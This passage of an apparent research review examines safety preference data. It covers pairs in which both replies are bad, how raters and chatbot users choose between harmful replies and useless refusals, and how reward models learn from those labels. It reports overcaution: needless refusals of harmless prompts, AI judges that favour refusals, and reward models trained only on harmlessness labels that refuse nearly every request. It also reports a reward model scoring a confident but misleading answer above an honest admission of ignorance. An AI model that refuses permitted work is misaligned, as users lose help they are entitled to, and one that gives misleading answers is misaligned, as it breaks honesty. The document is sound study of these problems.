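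The mix of prompts also changed. In the first round, about two thirds were safety-related prompts that the researchers classed as unsolved. By the third round, these and new red-teaming prompts made up 28 per cent, while prompts classed as solved had grown from 7 to 45 per cent. A team that kept only the prompts its model still handled badly would have seen a smaller fall in the share of both-bad pairs, or none. A high share may therefore indicate a weak model or very determined red-teamers.

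Sampling settings also affect the number of useless replies. Developers often make the two candidates differ by raising the temperature, which makes a model more likely to pick less probable words. BeaverTails used a temperature of 1.5, which is high. PKU-SafeRLHF later reported that high temperatures could produce garbled and meaningless text. After filtering out such text, it had 32 per cent less garbled or unclear content than BeaverTails. When a rater picks nonsense as the safest reply, the sampling settings may therefore have produced that nonsense.

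### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Some newer datasets contain almost no both-bad pairs because their developers choose which kinds of replies to pair. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of Nvidia's open models, describes safety data built this way. The developers generated replies with five open models and filtered them. They then paired a safe chosen reply with an unsafe rejected one on harmful prompts, and a safe answer with an over-refusal on safe prompts. Apart from the filter's mistakes, the share of pairs with two harmful replies should be close to zero. Because that share results from how the pairs were built, it doesn't measure how often two fresh replies from a current model would both be bad.

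Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, give a count of pairs in which neither reply is acceptable. A language model answered fixed questions about each prompt and reply, such as whether the reply was a refusal, and hand-written rules turned the answers into one of five verdicts. Of 481 pairs, 11 ended in a tie. In one of these, both replies were harmful, and in two, both were unjustified refusals. These three pairs make up 0.6 per cent of the total.

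That is far smaller than the older figures, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. No person judged the pairs, and there was no separate verdict for a non-answer. The rules also counted any substantive answer to a how-to request on a sensitive topic as harmful, even if it offered a safe alternative.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger set of human judgements, on clinical questions that were not written to provoke harm. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 choices between two replies. They also rated replies on a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative score meant misleading, unsafe or otherwise unacceptable content. Depending on the model, between 5 and 18 per cent of harmlessness ratings were negative. If the two replies failed independently, both would be harmful in only about 0.3 to 3 per cent of pairs.

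Failure rates varied by type of question. For questions about heart tracings (ECGs), Elhassan and colleagues report that 89.9 per cent of replies failed on harmlessness or accuracy, mostly because the models misread the image. At that rate, at least 80 per cent of ECG pairs would contain two failing replies, however they were matched. But their model-by-model table gives much lower ECG failure rates, between 35 and 53 per cent, which guarantee almost no such pairs. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both well behind current ones, so newer systems may do better. Still, a clinician choosing between two replies that misread the tracing had no acceptable option, even though nobody had asked for anything harmful.

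## How do people choose between a harmful reply and a useless one?

When developers tell raters to judge safety, the raters usually prefer a useless reply to a harmful one. Chatbot users, who get no such instructions, tend to vote for the reply that does what they asked, sometimes even when it is unsafe. Choices between two harmful replies are much less predictable. Most of the evidence is indirect, because preference datasets record which reply someone picked but rarely the reason.

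### Four rules a rater could follow

The simplest rule is for the rater to pick the less harmful reply and consider usefulness only if the two are equally harmful. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) includes a prompt that gives an AI judge this rule. The prompt also requires the judge to name a winner instead of replying "I can't assist", so the judge must choose too.

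Raters might instead weigh harm against usefulness, as if they gave each reply a net value:

net value = usefulness − w × harm

Here w is how much the rater cares about harm. A rater with a very large w almost always picks the less harmful reply, even if it is useless, while a rater with a w near zero picks the more helpful one.

A rater could also have a severity threshold, ignoring harm below a certain level and rejecting anything above it. For example, someone might tolerate advice on sneaking into a cinema but reject any advice on burglary. If both replies are above the threshold, this rule doesn't determine which one to choose.

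Finally, a rater who sees no important difference may pick almost at random, swayed by length, tone or whichever reply came first.

| Rule | Detailed tip or vague tip | Detailed tip or non-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety first | Vague tip | Non-answer |
| Harm weighed against usefulness | Depends on w | Depends on w |
| Severity threshold, tips below it | Detailed tip | Detailed tip |
| Severity threshold, tips above it | No winner | Non-answer |
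| Near-random pick | Either | Either |

Researchers can't infer from a single label which rule the rater used. A rater who prefers the useless reply to the harmful one may be putting safety first, weighing harm heavily against helpfulness, or guessing. To tell these apart, researchers need many choices, written reasons, or an option to reject both replies.

### What annotators do when they can reject both replies

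Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave annotators that option in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* They wanted to know why the labels in the HH dataset often conflict with the scores of well-regarded reward models. For each pair of replies, they counted how many of eight models from near the top of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, scored the chosen reply higher.

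| Reward models that agreed with the label | Harmless part | Helpful part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| One to three | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| Four to seven | 38.7% | 36.6% |
| All eight | 22.3% | 42.4% |

In the harmless part, most of the eight models disagreed with the human label in at least 39 per cent of pairs, compared with 21 per cent in the helpful part.

The researchers then drew 40 pairs at random from each of the four groups, half of them harmless and half helpful. Three annotators each judged all 160 pairs, giving 480 judgements. For each pair, they could answer that the chosen reply was better, the rejected reply was better, both were good or both were bad, and they explained each answer in writing. The researchers asked them to consider harmlessness and helpfulness but, like Anthropic, let them decide what those words meant.

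For a large share of the harmless pairs, most annotators answered "both are bad", especially when the reward models were split. The models could not reject both replies, so two equally poor replies could easily divide them. The annotators reached a majority answer on more than 90 per cent of the pairs in every group.

The annotators' overall agreement was still modest. Fleiss's kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators, ranged from "fair" (above 0.2) to "moderate" (above 0.4). Agreement was higher for the harmless pairs than for the helpful ones. Yeh and colleagues suggest this is because annotators readily agreed when both replies were bad.

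The researchers read the written reasons and sorted the problems into six sources of unreliability. They did this separately for three kinds of doubtful pair: those where the annotators and all eight models contradicted the original label, those where the majority verdict was "both are bad", and those where the annotators disagreed with each other.

| Source of unreliability | Original label opposed | "Both are bad" | Annotators disagreed |
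|---|---|---|---|
| The original rater made a clear mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People value different qualities | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People set different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both replies give harmful advice | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both replies are wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Some choices are clear mistakes. In one, a user already planning to play board games on a date asked for other ideas, and the chosen reply suggested board games again, while the rejected one offered dancing, hiking and cooking. Other choices are matters of taste, as when one reply with travel tips recommends shopping and the other a zoo.

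Among the "both are bad" pairs, 39 per cent had harmful advice in both replies, such as workable ways to kill birds or cheat in exams. In another 36 per cent, both replies were wrong or irrelevant. One reply drifted into discussing television shows.

The other 25 per cent came from different criteria, including how much weight a person gives to harmlessness and helpfulness. Pairs of one harmful and one useless reply would fit this category. One annotator might object to both the harmful advice and the empty reply, while another might object to only one of them. But the category also covers differences over style, and Yeh and colleagues don't count the pairs of harmful and useless replies separately.

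The most common cause of disagreement, at 37 per cent, was that annotators saw the same faults but disagreed about how serious they were. Typically, one annotator rejected both replies while another thought one was good enough to win. These cases are the best direct evidence that people apply thresholds, and that the thresholds vary from person to person. Harmful advice in both replies caused none of the disagreements.

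The study is too small to support precise percentages. Each group contained only 20 harmless pairs, so a share of 50 per cent within a group would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The figures of 39, 36 and 25 per cent could be based on as few as 28 pairs. The sampling also gave equal weight to groups of very different sizes, so the overall mix of verdicts doesn't represent the HH dataset.

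Unlike Anthropic's red-teamers, the new annotators also considered helpfulness, so some apparent labeling mistakes in the harmless part may be reasonable answers to the question the red-teamers were asked.

### Two harmful replies: noisy judgement or guesswork?

Yeh and colleagues conclude that people who have to choose between two harmful replies pick arbitrarily. Their experiment can't confirm this, because their annotators could reject both. It shows that people often want to reject both, but they might still pick the less harmful reply fairly reliably when forced to choose.

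The reward-model scores suggest that the original labels were better than guesses overall. When all eight models scored the same reply higher in a pair from the harmless part, the human label matched about 74 per cent of the time. Random labels would match 50 per cent of the time. But these are presumably the easier pairs, and probably few of them contain two equally harmful replies.

BeaverTails annotators agreed only 61 per cent of the time on which reply was more harmless. Either of two very different kinds of behaviour would produce that figure.

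Suppose that annotators always agree on a share q of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest. Then

agreement = q + (1 − q) / 2

and 61 per cent agreement means that q is 0.22. Nearly four fifths of the choices would be guesses. Alternatively, suppose that one reply is always less harmful and that each annotator independently spots it with probability r. Then

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

and the same 61 per cent means that r is about 0.73. In this case every label would carry some information, though a quarter of them would be wrong.

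When both replies are harmful, raters probably choose the less harmful one usually if the difference is obvious, and almost at random if it isn't. Meta's results for Llama 2 fit this account, since its safety reward model had trouble only with the choices that annotators were unsure about. A rater with a severity threshold would behave in much the same way, because someone who finds both replies unacceptable still has to choose one.

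### Trained raters usually pick the useless reply

The evidence is clearer when only one reply is harmful. Kumar and colleagues' counts imply that raters chose the safe reply in about 98 per cent of such pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and about 82 per cent in the HH sample, which included ordinary requests for help.

However, a safe reply can also be helpful. Many of the preferred replies may have been refusals with explanations, which a rater could choose for their helpfulness as well as their safety. Chehbouni and colleagues address the question more directly. They observe that HH raters preferred non-answers to toxic replies, and call this understandable. But raters may have chosen some of the non-answers in their count over a refusal or another non-answer, rather than over a toxic reply.

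In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break down the differences between the two replies in each pair into a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after allowing for differences in length.

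In the HH dataset, a reply that complied with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing was 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred. A reply that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was also 14 points less likely to be preferred. The penalty for uncertainty or deflection probably comes mostly from the larger, helpfulness part of the dataset, where workers had little reason to reward a deflection.

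These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that any feature caused a rater's choice. The findings still support the view that raters put safety first when their instructions are about harm, but they don't show that the same people would choose a non-answer in every setting. Raters would probably give harm very little weight under instructions that put helpfulness first, such as those OpenAI used for InstructGPT's training data.

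### Users vote against refusals

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where anyone can type their own prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. Nobody tells voters to consider safety. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these votes, all from single-prompt conversations.

He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier that sorted the rest with 88 per cent accuracy. He called a reply an "ethical refusal" if it declined for legal, moral or safety reasons. This category includes both evasive replies, such as a bare "I cannot help with that request", and explained refusals, such as one that offers legal alternatives. He called a reply a "technical refusal" if it declined because of the model's own limits, such as having no access to live prices.

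Users disliked refusals, especially ethical ones. Ordinary replies won 36 per cent of their comparisons, compared with 16 per cent for technical refusals, in which the model said it couldn't help, and 8 per cent for ethical refusals, in which it said it wouldn't. Against ordinary replies, ethical refusals won 4 per cent.

This doesn't show that users prefer harmful replies. About 70 per cent of the ethical refusals were to prompts that OpenAI's automatic content filter didn't flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. In many of these comparisons the other reply was presumably harmless, so users were rejecting needless refusals.

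Users were only slightly more accepting of ethical refusals when the filter had flagged the prompt. Refusals won 11 per cent of these comparisons, lost 43 per cent and tied the rest. Excluding ties, they won about 20 per cent on flagged prompts and 11 per cent on the others. Refusals should win most of the decided votes on genuinely dangerous prompts if users strictly put safety first, while danger should make no difference if users care only about usefulness. The results fall between these two patterns but much closer to the second, which is consistent with users giving harm little weight or counting it only above a high threshold.

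Some of the improvement may come from the other model, which was probably also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt. When both models refuse, the user's vote doesn't show whether they would accept a harmful answer.

Movva and colleagues found more direct evidence in their LMArena data, where refusing the user's request cut a reply's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature. In the pairs where this feature was most pronounced, one reply correctly refused a toxic request while the other was often unsafe, and users overwhelmingly chose the less safe reply. Users also disfavoured replies that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, and still disfavoured them after the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal.

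Payment alone can't explain the contrast with Anthropic's raters. In the PRISM dataset, recruited participants discussed values and controversial topics with chatbots, and replies that wouldn't take a position lost 14 points. The task probably matters more. A red-teamer asks for burglary tips to test a model, while someone asking for themselves usually wants an answer. Arena voters also choose to take part, so they may not represent chatbot users in general.

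Users' behaviour outside voting sites is more mixed. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared what users did after the same model refused or answered near-identical prompts, all at least slightly risky, in two large collections of real conversations. For 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

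The largest drop followed refusals by the original GPT-4 of March 2023. One of the six unclear cases, a version of GPT-3.5, had a positive estimate, which Kireyev attributes to users who retried the refused request. Users may therefore send another message because they are frustrated, or leave because they accept the refusal. These figures are a better measure of how much refusals hurt a chatbot company than of what users would choose.

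### A better refusal loses less often

Pasch found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the length of an ethical refusal was associated with a rise of 9 percentage points in its chance of winning, which is large compared with the average of 8 per cent. Refusals that addressed the subject of the prompt also did slightly better than generic ones. Longer refusals may win more often because they contain explanations or alternatives, though length is a crude measure of either.

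In experiments reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted worst to direct refusals, and partial compliance worsened their reactions least relative to a full answer. The type of reply explained about 22 per cent of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's intent explained only 0.04 per cent. People who rate refusals thus seem to respond mainly to the reply itself, and much less to what the user might do with an answer.

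Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. These refusals concerned the system's ability to answer rather than harm, and participants may not have noticed that the made-up answers were false. In a preference vote, a harmful or mistaken reply can likewise beat an honest refusal because voters don't notice its fault.

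Expert raters can recognize more of these faults, but their votes still don't work as safety ratings. Elhassan and colleagues compared clinicians' votes with the scores the same clinicians gave each reply. In 39 to 46 per cent of votes, depending on the safety criterion, the winning reply scored no higher than the losing one. In 19.8 per cent, it scored no higher on any of the safety criteria. Many of these were presumably ties between two safe replies, where it makes sense to choose on other grounds, but it's impossible to tell which ones from the votes alone.

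### Do AI judges side with raters or with users?

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, judge the same pairs of replies that Chatbot Arena users had judged. The table shows how each rated ethical refusals.

| Judge | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
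| Arena users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 32% |

The AI judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than users did. GPT-4o declared far fewer ties, which explains part of the jump from 8 to 31 per cent, but the gap remains when ties are excluded. For technical refusals, the judges' win-to-loss ratio was much closer to the users'. This suggests that the models favour expressions of caution in particular, perhaps because their training rewarded them.

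Both AI judges still rejected ethical refusals more often than they chose them. That puts them between Arena users and raters who follow a safety-first rule. Most of the refused prompts were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that the judges prefer harmful replies to refusals.

AI judges also disagree with trained raters. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4-turbo assess the replies in the HH dataset for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the human label in about 70 per cent of pairs. A separate reward model disagreed with the label on some pairs both before and after training on the dataset, and GPT-4-turbo agreed with the label in only 34 per cent of those. The two models therefore tended to disagree with the same human labels. Those labels may be mistakes, or the models may judge harmlessness by a standard that the raters didn't use.

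An AI judge's preferences also depend on its instructions. Pasch used a standard prompt to have the models pick the better answer, without specifying how much safety should count. A safety-first prompt should produce choices much closer to those of safety raters.

### Would the same person choose the same way again?

A rule helps explain a label only if raters apply it consistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't reflect a settled preference. They looked for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once, and counted ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

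In PRISM, 20 per cent of these repeated ratings were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36 per cent were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Scores for useless replies varied in a similar way. One PRISM participant scored a reply that merely repeated the prompt at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. Another participant gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader had in mind. If so, the same person might choose an evasive reply one day and reject it the next, even though their values hadn't changed.

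In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

The 18.6 per cent refers to verdicts on prompts, not to preference labels that would reverse. The abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the results section reports them as the gap between the two halves of the group. Removing one half would move the average by only about half that.

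The change also doesn't prove that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary, so strict raters may pass the filter more easily. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Comparisons may be more stable than scores. The researchers picked four pairs of prompts in which one was clearly more harmful. People rated the less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in only 7.9 per cent of cases, whereas their scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. This is encouraging for preference labels, which only require people to get the order right, but the test used just seven pairs of prompts, and people did not have to choose between replies.

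People also differ in what they count as harmful, which adds to the noise. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an AI judge checked the same 1,050 prompts and replies. All three gave the same verdict in 90 per cent of cases, but one person found 161 replies harmful, the other 103, and the AI judge 163. Overall agreement was high because most replies were plainly harmless, even though the two people differed widely in what they counted as harmful.

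In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. They agreed moderately on whether a prompt was harmful (kappa = 0.55), and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels on a four-point scale. Again, the disagreement seems to come more from different thresholds than from opposite ideas of harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so these traits would give developers little help in predicting who will be unreliable. Groups could still differ in how severely they judge harm, even if each group judges it consistently.

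Asking more people reduces random error. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preference ratings for text and speech, found that three or four raters per item gave moderate reliability and about nine gave good reliability. Each HH label records one person's choice. Extra raters can't remove a bias they share, so nine Arena users would probably reject a refusal more reliably than a single user would.

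## What does a reward model learn from a choice between two bad replies?

A preference label doesn't record that both replies were bad, so a reward model can learn what an acceptable reply looks like only from other pairs. The result depends on which features of the preferred replies the model learns to score highly.

### Only the gap between scores counts

The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability. If reply A has the score s(A) and reply B has the score s(B), the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

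P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Each label then produces a loss, which is large when the model considered the rater's choice unlikely:

loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

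Suppose a rater prefers the vague cinema tip to the detailed one. A reward model could score the pair in many ways, including these four.

| Vague tip (chosen) | Detailed tip (rejected) | Gap | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The top two rows have the same loss, although the scores in the first look like approval of both tips and those in the second look like disapproval of both. Adding 100 to both scores wouldn't change the loss either. So the model can't learn from the label that both tips are unacceptable. Bai and colleagues call the scores "not directly meaningful" for this reason, and looked at differences between scores when they tested their reward models for gender bias.

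The missing zero point is only a limited problem in training, because the chatbot is in effect choosing among replies to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change which is best. If an explained refusal scores above both tips, the chatbot can still learn to give it. A zero point matters more to a developer who wants to block every reply below some standard. Some researchers train a separate cost model to provide that zero point.

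Scores can also carry some absolute information, even though the loss doesn't require it, because the same network scores every prompt. Bai and colleagues ran their reward models on a few thousand conversations from another project, with every chatbot reply labeled harmful or not harmful. The harmful replies scored significantly lower, although they came from different conversations and nobody had compared them with the harmless ones.

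A gap of 1 also means the same thing whether the replies are about cinema tickets or explosives, because it measures how reliably raters prefer one reply, not how much harm the other could do. Bai and colleagues used the scores directly as rewards because earlier work had, but saw "no good reason" for doing so. They suggested that penalizing bad behaviour more heavily might improve a chatbot's worst replies.

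### A reply that nobody compared

Suppose raters see only the detailed tip, the vague tip and the non-answer about popcorn, and they put safety first. A reward model might give these replies scores of −1, 0 and 1, respectively. No label involves the explained refusal, so its score could be 3 or −3 without affecting the loss.

The reward model scores a refusal by its wording, using what it has learned from similar text elsewhere. The harmless part of the HH dataset contains some acceptable refusals. But when all the candidate replies to a prompt were bad, the model can score a good one only by generalizing from other text.

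That generalization can go wrong because the preferred reply usually differs from the rejected one in several ways. Suppose labelers repeatedly prefer "Sorry, I'm not sure what you mean" to detailed tips of various kinds. The preferred reply is short, vague and apologetic, and it contains no instructions. Any of these features would explain the labels equally well, but the reward model would score other replies differently depending on which feature it learned to reward.

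| Feature that gets the credit | Explained refusal to the cinema question | Clear steps for booking a cinema ticket |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful instructions | Scores well | Scores well |
| No instructions of any kind | Scores well | Scores badly |
| Apology | Scores well only if it apologizes | Scores badly |
| Brevity | Scores badly if it is long | Scores badly if it is long |
| Vagueness | Scores badly, since it gives reasons and alternatives | Scores badly |

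Only the feature "no harmful instructions" gives sensible results in both columns. It is also the hardest to learn, because the model has to infer what the instructions are for.

The same labels can fit very different scores for the explained refusal. Suppose a reply scores *a* points for containing no instructions for sneaking in and *b* points for being brief. The detailed tip has neither feature and scores 0, while the short apology has both and scores *a* + *b*. If raters prefer the apology 88 per cent of the time, the best fit is *a* + *b* = 2. The explained refusal contains no instructions but isn't brief, so it scores *a*. If all the points come from brevity, *a* is 0 and the refusal ties with the detailed tip. If they all come from the absence of instructions, *a* is 2 and the refusal ties with the apology. The refusal would score above the apology only if the model penalised brevity,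 and nothing in these labels supports such a penalty.

Other pairs have to provide that reason. A long refusal that beats a short harmful reply would show that brevity isn't what matters, and an explained refusal that beats a curt apology would show that explanations add value. Helpfulness labels can also train the model to score detailed replies higher, though this may include detailed harmful ones.

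### Which features get the credit in practice?

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a simple model to the HH data. The model scores a reply by adding up weights for 50 features described in words. "Includes educational content" had the highest weight, at 0.283, while "implies a misunderstanding" had a weight of −0.215. This lowers the score of a reply like "I'm not sure what you mean", even though annotators often preferred such replies in the harmless part of the data. The negative weight probably comes from the helpful part, which is larger.

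No single surface feature seems to account for the labels. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to tell chosen from rejected replies in the HH data. All ten scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.84 when the models were also given four measurements of each reply: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt. Each measurement had only a weak effect on its own, and combinations mattered more. This makes sense for refusals, which are good or bad depending on the request.

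Some researchers have built tools that show which features a reward model relies on. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that calculates its score from features people can interpret, so developers can trace a high score to its causes. *SAFER* (2025) used a similar method and found that one feature in a reward model responds to refusals of illegal or harmful requests.

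*SAFER* also includes a pair of replies to a writer who asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen reply suggests dark and unsettling descriptions, while the rejected one refuses to help poison any living being or the environment. Pairs like this teach a model that refusing can be a mistake. Red-teaming data presumably contains few of them, since most of its prompts are meant to provoke harmful replies.

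A reward model can also give a reply credit for appearing to make an effort. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a reward model trained by Bai and colleagues scored the better reply higher 86 per cent of the time. But on three pairs, it scored a polished but misleading answer well above an unhelpful reply that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The model gave a much higher score to a reply that claimed to have searched Google and then gave the number of electors as 270 (there are 538) than to one that said it didn't know. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so the replies may have been unlike anything in the training data.

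### What arbitrary choices do to the scores

If raters see no real difference between two bad replies, their choices may be close to random. Suppose that a share p of them picks reply A. The average loss for the pair is then

−p × ln P − (1 − p) × ln(1 − P)

where P is the predicted chance of picking A. The loss is lowest when P equals p, which gives

score gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Share of raters choosing A and B | Fitted score gap |
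|---|---|
| 50 and 50 per cent | 0 |
| 65 and 35 per cent | 0.62 |
| 73 and 27 per cent | 0.99 |
| 90 and 10 per cent | 2.20 |

When labelers split evenly between two bad replies, their labels do little harm. They lead the reward model to score the replies equally, which is right if the replies are equally bad. An even split between two equally good replies would have the same effect, so the labels don't teach the model that both replies are bad.

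A 65/35 split is harder to interpret. One reply may be slightly less harmful, and some raters may have missed it. Or raters may see no difference in harm but slightly prefer shorter or more polite text. The fitted gap is 0.62 in both cases, but in the second the model has learned to reward a style.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses this problem for raters who don't pay full attention and partly rely on habits, such as favouring concise answers or familiar formats. In simplified form,

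fitted gap = attention × real gap + habit gap

Suppose two replies are both harmful, and the less dangerous one should score 1 point higher. If raters give that difference only a fifth of their attention and habitually favour the other reply's format by 0.5 points, the fitted gap is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the more dangerous reply scores higher. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* also shows that redesigning the reward model wouldn't solve the problem, because without further assumptions, many combinations of real preference, attention and habit would produce the same choices. Pairs of bad replies seem especially vulnerable to this error, since a rater who dislikes both has little reason to study them closely.

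In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025), people tended to rank all reconstructions below a certain quality as equal, but often ranked no reconstruction slightly above a totally wrong one. 3D reconstruction is a very different field, but if people judge chatbot replies the same way, a reward model fitted to their choices would give two harmful replies about the same score and a non-answer a slightly higher one.

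Random choices also weaken what the reward model learns from careful ones. If raters follow a safety rule 90 per cent of the time, the fitted gap between the two replies' rewards is 2.20. If two fifths of the choices are random instead, the less harmful reply wins 74 per cent of the time and the gap falls to 1.05. The reward model still scores the less harmful reply higher, but the chatbot gets less extra reward for choosing it.

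If agreement among BeaverTails annotators is low because each is correct about 73 per cent of the time, a reward model should learn a gap of about 1 on every pair. If it is low because annotators guess on most pairs, the model should learn large gaps on a few pairs and none on the others, so it would learn nothing from most both-bad pairs.

All these calculations assume many labels per pair, but the HH dataset has only one. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculated that estimating a pair's true split to within ten percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels for splits between 30/70 and 70/30, depending on the split and the level of confidence required.

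When a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies' scores grows, so that pair alone doesn't limit the gap. Other pairs with similar replies and opposite labels have to limit it, along with a cap on how long training runs. Random choices therefore cancel out only if the model treats the pairs as alike, and a very large model could memorize some of the pairs.

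Lin and colleagues also checked whether small score gaps indicate doubtful labels. They had GPT-4 judge 512 HH pairs 12 times each, then sorted the pairs by the gap between the scores a trained reward model gave the two replies. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half the pairs and matched the original label 83 per cent of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time for fewer than 40 per cent of pairs and matched the original label less than half the time. So the reward model gave close scores to many pairs on which GPT-4's verdicts varied, but its scores alone don't show whether both replies were bad.

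Developers who have several votes per pair can train on the vote share instead of a single winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) points out that a tied vote still affects this training by pushing the two replies towards equal scores. Its method, a variant of DPO, multiplies the score gap by 2p − 1, where p is the vote share, so a tied pair has no effect. Neither approach distinguishes two terrible replies from two excellent ones.

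### Mixing helpful and harmless labels

Pairs of bad replies leave much undetermined, so what a reward model learns from the rest of its data matters. To test how helpful and harmless labels interact, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpful to all harmless in steps of 10 percentage points. They then measured how well each model predicted both kinds of label.

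Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels or only on harmlessness labels did much worse than chance on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing about the other kind should be right half the time, so these models had learned something close to the opposite of what those labels reward, presumably because the reply that does what a red-teamer asks is often the harmful one. Models trained on a mixture of both could do well on both, and the proportions mattered less for larger models.

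The researchers found the same pattern when they kept the data fixed and gave the harmlessness labels more weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent for their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by only 1.5 per cent for their largest, with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

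*RMB*, a later benchmark, seems at first to show a trade-off even among strong reward models. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used it to test 19 models, including general chatbots acting as judges, on more than 18,000 pairs of replies that GPT-4 had scored. They ranked the top ten separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57. They conclude that it is hard for a reward model to judge both well.

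That conclusion is too strong. Picking the ten models with the highest overall scores tends to create a negative correlation by itself, because a model that is weak on one quality can make the list only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between pairwise accuracy on helpfulness and on harmlessness is about +0.69, and even within the top ten it is close to zero. Models that judge helpfulness well therefore usually judge harmlessness well too, although the best at one are often not the best at the other.

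In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) isolated the effect of the labels by training 54 small reward models on helpful HH labels, harmless HH labels or both. One of their tests, XSTest, checks whether a model scores a refusal higher when the request is dangerous and an answer higher when it only sounds dangerous.

| Training labels | Correct when refusing is right | Correct when answering is right | Average of the two |
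|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52% |
| Helpful only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75% |

The harmless-only models preferred the refusal almost every time, whatever the request. They generalized in one useful way, learning to score refusals above harmful answers even though few of the chosen replies in the harmless data are acceptable refusals. But they learned almost nothing about when a refusal is appropriate. The test also doesn't compare an explained refusal with a non-answer, so it can't show whether the models would prefer the better of two harmless replies.

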